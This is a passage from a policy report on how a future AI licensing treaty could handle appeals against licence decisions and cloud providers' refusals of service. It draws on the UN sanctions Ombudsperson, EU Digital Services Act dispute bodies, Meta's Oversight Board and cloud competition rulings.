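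The two reports give dates for five recently decided cases, from which one can work out where the time went:

| Case | Collecting information | Dialogue and report | Waiting for the committee to hear the report | Hearing to decision | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 184 days | 121 days | 101 days | Same day | 406 days | Refused |
| 107 | 183 days | 122 days | 59 days | 63 days | 427 days | Removed |
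| 108 | 182 days | 121 days | 79 days | Same day | 382 days | Refused |
| 109 | 183 days | 122 days | 56 days | 60 days | 421 days | Removed |
| 111 | 182 days | 122 days | 85 days | Same day | 389 days | Refused |

Both successful petitioners waited about two months after the hearing, while the committee decided to keep the other three names on the list the same day it heard the report. This fits the 2011 rule, which gives members 60 days to object to a removal. People who should be removed therefore wait longer than those who should stay listed. The petitioner in case 109 then waited another 26 days for formal notice.

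The Ombudsperson spent about half of each case collecting information, mostly from governments. In two cases that finished in mid-2024, seven states did not reply. Translation has added delay, because the committee receives each report in six languages and the UN is short of money. In one case the Ombudsperson had no travel budget to interview the petitioner, and the committee had to extend the deadline by two months.

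### Where the protection stops

The Ombudsperson handles petitions for only one UN sanctions list. People under any other UN sanctions have only the Focal Point, which the Security Council agreed to strengthen in July 2024. Malta, which sponsored the reform with the United States, told the Council that the new Focal Point would deal directly with petitioners. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities to Get Off Sanctions*, the committees still decide but must now give the petitioner a reason. The draft put to the vote (UN Security Council, 2024) applied the new procedure to every petition submitted from the day of its adoption. But the United Nations told petitioners on its website that the procedure would start only once the Secretary-General had appointed a new Focal Point.

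Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it was. By March 2025 the Ombudsperson had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for seeing classified information, and one for a single case. Since 2024 petitioners have received the full report on their case, with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. The reports are not public, so new petitioners cannot learn from earlier cases which arguments work. The Ombudsperson has suggested publishing edited reports on people who have been removed from the list, but has acknowledged that governments might then share less information.

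The post of Ombudsperson is fragile. It was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Historical Guide of the Ombudsperson Process through Security Council resolutions* shows that the office issued an "update" in February 2018 instead of its usual report. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who took over in 2022, worked on a consultant's contract whose funding the UN could not guarantee for long periods. He gave nearly seven months' notice so that the UN could avoid another gap, and his resignation took effect in October 2025.

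Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the Council had not agreed on chairs for any of its sanctions committees, including the one that receives the reports. China and Russia do not recognise the committee for Iran, and the members settle all the chairs as a package. Chairs handle requests to add and remove names, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), so a dispute about Iran can delay petitions from people with no connection to it. By 19 August the deadlock had lasted eight months, and Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported a joint protest by the ten elected members and the five countries due to join them. The terrorism committee still removed seven names on 21 May, according to United Nations' *Le Comité des sanctions du Conseil de sécurité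 contre l'EIIL (Daech)* (2026).

Powerful states can get names removed much faster when they want to. In November 2025 the Security Council took Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and its interim interior minister off the terrorism list with a single resolution, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing from the Chairs of the Counter-Terrorism-Related Committees* (2025). That was a diplomatic decision about Syria, and it doesn't help petitioners in whom no government takes an interest.

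### Who could appeal against a licence decision

A laboratory whose licence the authority has withdrawn should be able to petition in its own name, without first persuading its government to act. A board member accused in a secret report should have the same right, since the accusation may still affect that person at their next employer. A laboratory in a country outside the treaty needs this right even more, because its government has no seat on any committee.

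If a national authority keeps the register, a national court or tribunal is the obvious place to appeal, as with any other licence. An international authority would probably be immune from lawsuits in national courts. The treaty would then need to set up its own appeal body. Otherwise, laboratories would challenge the local law that puts the authority's decisions into effect, as Kadi did.

European courts would probably hear such a challenge. They would also have less reason to defer than they had over the UN list, because the UN Charter puts a state's duty to obey the Security Council above its other treaty obligations, and an ordinary AI treaty would have no such priority. Under *Al-Dulimi*, drafters who wanted to exclude the courts would have to say so explicitly in the treaty.

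American courts matter more in practice, because the largest cloud firms are American. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, should have been allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence before President Obama ordered it to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. But Ralls owned property in the United States, and a foreign laboratory that only wants to rent chips there might not have the same right.

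Winning in court would also achieve less for some laboratories than it did for Kadi. When a court strikes a name off a blacklist, the person is free again. A licensing system forbids large training runs unless the register shows a licence, so a laboratory that gets a refusal annulled still has no licence. The court would have to order the authority to decide again by a fixed date. If the authority had instead withdrawn an existing licence, annulling the withdrawal should revive it. Even then, a European judgment would not bind an American hyperscaler if American law required the firm to follow the international register.

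The evidence should be easier to handle than in terrorism cases. Most of the evidence that decides a licence application comes from the laboratory itself, including the size of the run, the safety tests and the list of owners, so the authority can disclose its reasoning without exposing an informant. It would be reasonable to ask an applicant to show that its plans meet the rules, and to ask the authority to justify revoking a licence. Secret intelligence would matter in a minority of cases, and the *Kadi* approach could work for those.

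A treaty could not copy the UN model's 14-month process, because the laboratory would lose its chips long before it ended. But a review could be faster under a treaty, because the licensing authority would already hold the file, whereas the Ombudsperson has had to rely on information volunteered by governments all over the world. The authority could have five working days to give the file to the reviewer, who would then have two weeks to decide. There should not be many cases, since the Ombudsperson accepted fewer than eight petitions a year on average and the number of frontier training runs would also be small.

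The UN's 2011 default is worth copying. If the reviewer recommended restoring a licence, the register would change after a few days unless the member states voted to stop it. Letting a single state block the change would be riskier here than at the UN, because a state with its own AI companies might want to delay a foreign competitor.

### Does review weaken a security regime?

Governments raised serious objections to outside review of the UN list. A state may stop sharing intelligence if a foreign judge could read it. If courts in one region refuse to enforce a listing, money will flow there. A reviewer can also unfreeze money by mistake, and that money might fund an attack. This last objection is stronger for AI, because a government can freeze an account again but cannot recall a released model.

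The UN record weakens some of these objections. Governments continued to share secrets, at least in part, under the 22 arrangements, and the committee continued to add names. The Ombudsperson's process ended in refusal in almost a third of cases, and recently in about half, so it has hardly been a formality. *Kadi* also preserved the element of surprise by allowing governments to freeze assets first and give reasons later.

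There is no public count of how many people returned to terrorism after being removed from the list, so nobody can show that review did no harm. The reports on each case are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the reviewer's judgement, whether it favoured removal or not.

Refusing review was also bad for security. In 2008 and 2010, European judges struck down measures that enforced the UN list because the people on it had no effective way to challenge them. The Ombudsperson did not fully satisfy the judges, who still ruled for Kadi in 2013. But the Ombudsperson process had already removed him from the list, so the judgment no longer forced European governments to choose between the Security Council and their own courts. An AI treaty without any review would risk the same conflict. If the courts of even one large jurisdiction refused to enforce the register, unlicensed developers could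 train their models there.

A two-week review adds almost no danger if the run stays paused. The risk is that the reviewer wrongly restores a licence. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer to agree before the largest runs resume. This would take a few more days, but the laboratory would still get an answer from someone other than the body that withdrew its licence.

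## Appeals against the firm

If the licence register is accurate but a cloud firm misapplies it, the licensing authority has nothing to correct. For example, a firm might refuse to serve a licensed laboratory because the firm's software has confused a board member with a sanctioned person of the same name. The laboratory then needs the firm to review the decision and, if that fails, an outsider who can overrule the firm.

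Social media companies run large appeals systems of this kind. They remove posts and close accounts by the million, largely with software, and users dispute many of these decisions. European law now sets rules for how users can do this. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also set up a court-like body to review its decisions.

### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 17, a firm that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a *statement of reasons*. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or contract term the firm relied on. It must also disclose whether software made the decision and explain how to challenge it.

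Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform itself, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and it may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an *out-of-court dispute body*, a private organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. In Germany that regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which also coordinates enforcement of the Act there. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine certified bodies in eight countries. Users pay nothing, apart from a nominal fee in Hungary, and platforms cover the costs. A body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. The user can still go to court.

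In December 2025, a photographer from Czechia appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre reviewed the picture and recommended restoring it for adults, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta did so in March.

### How often platforms lose and how often they comply

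Platforms themselves make most of the corrections to their decisions. According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years. The platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million.

Far fewer disputes go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026, and about half were eligible. It examined the disputed material in 2,907 cases and decided against the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59 per cent. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the material, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the rate to 88 per cent, but the centre had not checked whether those users were right.

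The rate also depends on the type of dispute:

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the material | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Account suspensions are the closest parallel to losing a cloud service, and they are where outside review has worked worst. Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, and they often reply that they can't find it or send something useless, such as the user's profile text. The 35 per cent may make the platforms look better than they are, if they supplied material mainly in cases they expected to win. But most of the banned users may have deserved suspension.

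Winning an appeal against a platform often changes nothing. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks whether platforms end up treating the disputed material as it recommended. Eder and colleagues report that they did so in 64.9 per cent of cases overall, but in close to 90 per cent at TikTok and around 13 per cent at Meta. Fewer than 7 per cent of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should follow its recommendations, but that interest does not easily explain the gap between two platforms facing the same reviewer.

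The procedure can help even without a ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Of completed cases, 35.8 per cent ended at that stage, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another.

### What a reversal rate shows

A platform that loses 59 per cent of its disputes may have a different error rate across all its decisions, because users appeal when they feel wronged, have the time and think they might win. The undisputed decisions may be much better on average, or the users affected by them may have given up.

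*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, shows that appeal figures are still useful. Its three authors, who work for Meta, point out that each successful appeal is a mistake the platform has admitted, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. This minimum holds whoever chooses to appeal, though it is far below the true number if few people do.

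In an invented example, a hyperscaler refuses 40 licence holders in a year. Ten appeal and eight win, so the reversal rate is 80 per cent. If the reviewer is always right, at least eight of the 40 refusals (20 per cent) were wrong. All 30 unchallenged refusals might also have been wrong, so the share of wrong refusals could be as high as 95 per cent.

Even a range that wide can show that a firm has broken a promise. Suppose the hyperscaler had promised that no more than one refusal in ten would be wrong. Eight successful appeals out of 40 refusals would prove that it missed the target, even with no information about the customers who did not appeal. This would still be true if three of the eight reversals were mistakes. A regulator could therefore learn something from very few appeals if it also knew the total number of refusals and had made the firm state its target in advance. Agarwal and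 colleagues note that the Digital Services Act does not require such a target.

The method works only if the reviewer applies the same rule to the same evidence. If the laboratory later sends a passport that clears its board member, the hyperscaler may have been reasonable to stop service when it did, and its only mistake may have been not asking for the passport first. A regulator would do better to record reversals based on new evidence separately, because counting them as ordinary mistakes would give firms a reason to ignore such evidence.

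A low number of successful appeals proves very little about how well the firm decides. Customers may choose not to appeal because its decisions are sound, because appeals take too long, or because they still hope to rent chips from the firm next year.

### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would let outsiders review its hardest decisions. The resulting Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members, who include lawyers and other experts from around the world, judge Meta's decisions against its policies and values and against international human rights law.

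The Board chooses its cases and takes very few. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, or one decision for roughly every 8,600 appeals. Meta referred eight of the cases. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether to restore or remove a post. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but need not follow.

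Meta usually loses the cases its Oversight Board reviews. It lost four of the first five, according to Fortune (2021). Gizmodo's *Facebook's Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds* reports that the Board overturned 75 per cent of the 12 decisions it reviewed in 2022, out of nearly 1.3 million appeals. The Board looks for cases that raise a serious problem, so these rates are almost useless for judging Meta's other decisions.

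Of the Oversight Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were *summary decisions*. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that these cover posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case. The prospect of outside review was apparently enough to make Meta review these cases properly, which is encouraging for anyone designing a similar body. However, the hundreds of thousands of users whose cases the Board did not select may not have received the same scrutiny.

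The Oversight Board's influence on policy is hard to measure. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, credits Meta with implementing 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives 74 per cent, but that includes recommendations still in progress and work that Meta says it was already doing. By August 2025, published evidence showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations and partly implemented 47 more.

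Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money because it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), although the Board's annual report mentions only a single contribution of $30 million. In May 2026 Meta added another $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed the money as securing the Board's work through 2028 and said Meta would keep referring difficult cases. But unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly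 in 2026, might stop it after 2028 and had been sending fewer cases.

### Accountability or the appearance of it?

Douek (2024), its main academic critic, finds in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the Board achieved real independence, exposed some of Meta's hidden systems and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years. But its rulings bind Meta only as long as Meta agrees to be bound. She also argues that the Board avoids the hardest questions, and that it counts how many recommendations Meta adopts without finding out whether users are better off. Public respect for the Board is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, because a body can look like a court, with written opinions and public comments, and still leave the difficult decisions to the company.

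The Board's most famous case supports her. In 2021 Meta asked it whether to ban Donald Trump permanently, and the Board upheld his suspension but sent the question of a permanent ban back to Meta. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* adds that the Board can take most of a year to decide a case. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the Board publicly welcomed the company's new approach to fact-checking. It mostly stayed silent about the damaging revelations that followed, such as Meta's policy of letting its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, gave the Board a C and told Platformer that its funding "limits their willingness to push back".

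Klonick also thought the project had been worth doing. Before the Board existed, a campaign group in a small country had to know somebody at Facebook to get a hearing, but now it has a public place to complain. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, credits the Board with correcting errors in dozens of cases, mostly by restoring speech, but calls this a tiny fraction of the errors that users refer to it.

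Meta's Oversight Board has made the company somewhat more accountable, mainly by forcing it to explain itself, but ordinary users cannot count on it for a remedy because it hears so few of their appeals. A similar board at a hyperscaler, with only a few dozen disputes a year, could hear them all. Its dependence on the firm would be harder to avoid. A hyperscaler that created a board voluntarily could close it or cut its funding when the rulings became expensive, and an order to serve a customer on a $100 million run would cost the firm far more than an order to restore a photograph.

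For its first five years, Meta's Oversight Board could not hear ordinary appeals against account bans, and it began a pilot only in 2026. That June it found that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process at Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). On 2 December, the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another account case, about an Instagram user whose profile displayed Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur.

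### Does the Digital Services Act reach a cloud firm?

The Digital Services Act would give the laboratory little help. It distinguishes a *hosting service*, which stores information for its customers, from an *online platform*, which also spreads that information to the public at their request. Cloud computing generally counts as hosting, and it does not become a platform merely because somebody else's website or app runs on it. A cloud customer may therefore be entitled to reasons under Article 17, which applies to all hosting services, but not to the complaint system or the outside dispute body under Articles 20 and 21, which apply only to platforms.

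Even the right to reasons is doubtful, because Article 17 covers only restrictions that a firm imposes because a customer's information is illegal or breaks the firm's terms. If a provider suspended an EU laboratory's training run, the laboratory could argue that the partly trained model on the provider's disks is such information, since the Act's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful in relation to an activity. The provider could answer that it objected to the training, not to anything the laboratory had stored. A laboratory refused at sign-up would have an even weaker argument, because it never stored anything with the provider.

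France's dispute with Cloudflare shows how the Act applies to firms that run internet infrastructure. Cloudflare, an American company, offers a DNS service, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. On 9 July 2025 Arcom, the French media regulator, gave it 72 hours to stop people in France from reaching 19 web addresses that Arcom linked to Russian media under EU sanctions. The block was to last until the EU lifted the sanctions. EU DisinfoLab's *Cloudflare v. Arcom* describes the case.

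Cloudflare made procedural complaints that a denied customer might also make. It said that Arcom had not given adequate reasons, had not heard its side first, and should have warned the publishers or their hosts before turning to Cloudflare. It also objected that the order required a result without specifying how to achieve it. Users could get round the block by switching to another DNS service, while Cloudflare would have to rebuild part of its network. Cloudflare wanted the EU's Court of Justice to decide whether Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, which covers official orders against illegal content, allowed such an order. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, dismissed the challenge on 15 July 2026, a year after the order.

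Arcom acted under French law and the EU's sanctions rules. Cloudflare based one of its arguments on the Digital Services Act, and the order went to the Lisbon office that represents Cloudflare in the EU under the Act. But the Act gave website owners no remedy. If Cloudflare had blocked a twentieth site by mistake, the owner could not have used Articles 17, 20 or 21, because a DNS service neither stores websites nor publishes them. The owner would have had to persuade Cloudflare or go to court.

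EU DisinfoLab reads the ruling as establishing that states can use open-ended orders to make infrastructure firms enforce EU sanctions. If so, European law can impose enforcement duties on firms that its complaint system does not cover. An AI treaty that required hyperscalers to take "appropriate measures" against unlicensed training would have the same gap. Each hyperscaler would choose its own measures, and a customer wrongly affected by them would have no equivalent of Appeals Centre Europe.

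### What carries over to AI licences

The order of the three steps would suit AI licences well. The firm gives its reasons, then reviews its decision, and an outsider gets involved only after that. The review took Google only minutes in Railway's case. For AI licences, an employee who did not make the first decision should carry it out, with a deadline of perhaps a day.

This timetable would be too slow for licence appeals. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. The cluster of 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example costs $1.2 million a day, so 65 idle days would cost $78 million, and the Act's normal limit of 90 days is as long as the whole run. But social media reviewers have thousands of cases, each worth little money, whereas a licence reviewer might have a few dozen a year at most and could assign a lawyer and an engineer to each one from the start.

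Reviewers would need an engineer because the evidence is more technical than, say, a photograph in a dispute about nudity. To decide whether two jobs were one training run, they would have to find out whether the second job started by loading the model that the first had saved. The provider's storage logs might show this, and the customer's code certainly would, but the customer won't want to show its code to a hyperscaler that has its own AI models. The provider may fear revealing how it detects disguised runs. Agreeing on how to share evidence can also take time. Appeals Centre Europe complained that it had received no help from YouTube, according to AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two later finalised a data-sharing agreement, under which YouTube sent its first files. A laboratory can't wait while lawyers draft such terms, so the treaty should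 settle them before the first dispute.

The customers are different too. The Act makes review free because hardly anybody would pay to dispute a decision about a Facebook post. A laboratory planning a $100 million run can pay a fee. Its lawyers would present its case well, but they would also fight over every procedural point, and the hyperscaler has more lawyers. A big customer could negotiate a contract clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, which would help if the provider later suspended its job. This would not help the laboratory that two hyperscalers refused, because it has no contract.

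Meta wrote the nudity rule that Appeals Centre Europe applied to the photograph and can rewrite it if it keeps losing, but a hyperscaler could not rewrite a treaty. That makes an outside ruling more valuable to the customer but riskier for everyone else. If one reviewer treats two linked jobs as a single run and another does not, laboratories will face different licensing thresholds depending on where they rent. A reviewer should be able to refer a disputed question about the treaty's meaning to the licensing authority, get an answer by a short deadline, and publish it without the customer's secrets.

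### What a reviewer would need

A reviewer's independence would depend mostly on who pays and who appoints it. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay the dispute bodies but users choose among them, so a body that often finds for users may attract more business. Appeals Centre Europe also began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes. It still decided against Facebook in 55 per cent of the removals it examined, so the grant does not seem to have deterred it from ruling against Meta. A reviewer of AI licences would be more vulnerable to financial pressure, because it would hear so few cases that its fees might come from only two or three hyperscalers. A levy on every provider, fixed in advance regardless of case outcomes, would be safer. Member states could appoint the reviewers for a single term, so that they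 would not have to please a hyperscaler or a government to keep their jobs.

The reviewer would also need the provider's logs, which the provider would have to preserve from the moment it refused or suspended the customer. For a register check, the reviewer needs the licence number, the time of the search and the result. For a name match, the reviewer needs the sanctions entry and a record of what the employee did to rule out a namesake. For a dispute about size, the reviewer needs the chip-hours and the measurements of how busy the chips were. If the provider did not produce the record in time, the reviewer could decide in the customer's favour, as Appeals Centre Europe does. The reviewer should do this only after confirming the customer's licence and limit with the authority, because otherwise an unlicensed run could go ahead when a provider loses a file.

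A reviewer could settle most register checks and name matches in one working day, but a technical dispute might take a week. For the cluster above, a week's wait costs $8.4 million, which is a lot for a small laboratory. The reviewer should therefore be able to let an already licensed run continue during the review if the provider's objection looks weak.

The 13 per cent figure for Meta is a good reason to make the decisions binding. But a government might later punish a provider for obeying an order to serve the customer, so the treaty would have to protect providers that follow a reviewer's order in good faith, just as it might protect those that rely on the register. The reviewer would also need to stop the provider, for a few days, from renting the disputed chips to somebody else. Otherwise the laboratory could win its appeal and find that no machines were left.

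The treaty would also have to create a duty to serve licence holders, at least where the provider has spare capacity and the customer can pay. The Digital Services Act offers no model for this, because it protects people who already have an account and gives nobody a right to open one. Without such a duty, the hyperscaler could admit that it had mistaken the board member for somebody else and still refuse to serve the laboratory.

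## Market power and conflicts of interest

Hyperscalers rent computing power to AI developers, own shares in some of them and sell AI models that compete with the developers' own. Under an AI treaty, hyperscalers would also check these developers' licences. A hyperscaler that refuses to serve a licensed laboratory may be doing so to avoid competition.

Critics of this arrangement make several claims, which need different evidence:

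| Claim | Who would suffer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement duties raise the costs of smaller providers | Small compute providers and firms trying to enter the market | Compliance costs that stay high for a provider with few customers, followed by closures or price rises |
| A hyperscaler can harm competitors by refusing them | AI developers | More refusals or longer waits for rivals than for similar customers, or internal documents showing the motive |
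| Official status entrenches the firms that hold it | Future competitors of those firms | Customers moving to approved providers because of the approval, and few newcomers obtaining it |

One of these claims can be true without the others. Compliance costs could ruin a small provider even if no hyperscaler refused a rival, and a ban on refusing rivals would not lower those costs.

### How concentrated the cloud market is

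Market shares depend on what counts as the market. The market research firm Synergy Research Group measures worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure services. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of the $143 billion spent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft had 20 per cent (Haranas, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*, 2026), which leaves 47 per cent for the other two. In the third quarter, spending reached $168 billion, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier, and Amazon's was three points lower (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

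*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives global market shares of about 28 per cent for Amazon, 21 per cent for Microsoft and 14 per cent for Google. These total only 63 per cent, so they are probably from an earlier quarter.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) separates raw infrastructure, such as processing and storage, from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) gives these ranges for 2024, covering the UK and the European Economic Area:

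| Service | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw infrastructure | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platform services | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

For comparison, Ramzanali (2025) calculates in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that the three largest firms in each industry hold 68 per cent of the American market for fixed broadband, 63 per cent for passenger airlines and 35 per cent for commercial banking. The cloud is therefore about as concentrated as some other industries that depend on expensive networks.

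These figures do not measure the rental of clusters large enough for a frontier training run, the market that would matter most under a treaty. A licensing authority would have to count the suitable clusters itself. The CMA found that renting accelerators is not a substitute for renting ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that the few customers who do it are mainly AI developers. It judged Amazon, Microsoft and Google strong in this business and other providers significantly weaker. Since then, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave have signed very large contracts with AI developers, so the first three may now be less dominant in training.

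Some AI developers are also becoming cloud companies. Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Its ranking probably reflects sales of access to its models, which Heim and colleagues would not count as providing compute. But if Anthropic began renting out clusters, it would have to check its competitors' licences too.

### The European gatekeeper decisions

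On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as *gatekeepers* under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law separate from the Digital Services Act. Gatekeepers are large digital services that businesses depend on to reach their customers, and the law places extra duties on them.

The Act normally identifies gatekeepers by size, based partly on whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud firms had escaped designation because they sell mostly to companies under contract, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can also designate a firm after investigating its market position, and it opened investigations into both services in November 2025.

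The European Commission found in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. It also found that their size and range of services make customers strongly dependent on them, that their proprietary technology makes it difficult to switch, and that large investments in AI reinforce all of this.

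In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called the companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, though it expected that role to grow. The market may have changed, or the two regulators may have interpreted similar evidence differently.

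Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until early June 2027, to comply. Kirkwood explains that Article 6(6) forbids them from restricting customers' ability to switch between software services that run on their clouds, and Article 6(9) requires them to let customers move data continuously and in real time. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

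In another investigation, which is still open, the Commission is assessing whether the Act's duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. Kirkwood notes that the Act's drafters wrote few of those duties with cloud services in mind.

Amazon will challenge the decision in court, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026). In comments carried by Euronext in June, an AWS spokesperson called the Act an "overlapping" layer of regulation because the EU's Data Act already covers the cloud. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. The complaint has some merit, since Google gained market share while Amazon lost it. Omitting Google would matter even more for an AI treaty, because Google competes directly with many of the laboratories whose licences it would check.

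The new duties would help a laboratory move its data from Azure to another cloud, but they would not help the 60-person laboratory, because the hyperscalers refused to serve it before it had any data to move.

### What Britain found and what followed

In July 2025, the CMA similarly found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. One reason was *egress fees*, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Another was that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so customers have to rebuild software when they move it. For illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would cost British customers around £500 million a year.

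The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating both companies for *strategic market status*, which under British law lets the CMA write rules for a particular firm. In March 2026 the board chose to rely on voluntary changes instead, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for switching customers for at least 180 days, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

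Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the approach was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Events so far give some support to both views. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the companies had dropped the switching fees and begun to connect their data centres, starting with Google's, but that the CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and move systems between clouds. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation, as Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) also reports.

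The CMA was tougher on Microsoft's software. It had found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some products, such as server software, than it charged some customers who ran the same products on Azure. This made Microsoft software more expensive to use on rival clouds. In October, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. A final decision is due by February 2027. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open.

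### What compliance would cost a small provider

If checking licences, keeping records and protecting them cost a provider $20 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a hyperscaler with cloud revenue of $100 billion, and 10 per cent for a provider with revenue of $200 million. If the smaller provider had a profit margin of 15 per cent, compliance would take two thirds of its profit. The hyperscaler could recover the whole cost by raising its prices by two cents in every $100.

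The real difference could be even larger. AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026). At that rate, $20 million would be about 0.01 per cent of its yearly total.

The result depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose $5 million of the hyperscaler's $20 million pays for systems that every provider needs, and the other $15 million rises with the number of customers. A small provider with a tenth as many customers would pay $6.5 million, or 3.25 per cent of its revenue. That is still a heavy burden, but the provider may be able to survive it.

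A provider with revenue of $200 million is also unlikely to host frontier training. The cluster of 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example would bring in $438 million a year if it were always rented, and a cost of $20 million would be 4.6 per cent of that. CoreWeave, with revenue of about $5 billion in 2025, would pay 0.4 per cent. If the treaty exempted providers that cannot host a run above the threshold, most small firms would avoid the cost. It would then fall mainly on a firm building its first large cluster, and might discourage that firm from entering the market.

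European privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can favour large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation taking effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Both effects had largely disappeared by the end of the year, though not among advertising suppliers. The study measured websites' choice of suppliers rather than the suppliers' compliance costs, so it supports the claim about cloud providers only indirectly. Published figures on what cloud providers of different sizes spend on compliance would be better evidence.

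### Checking a competitor's licence

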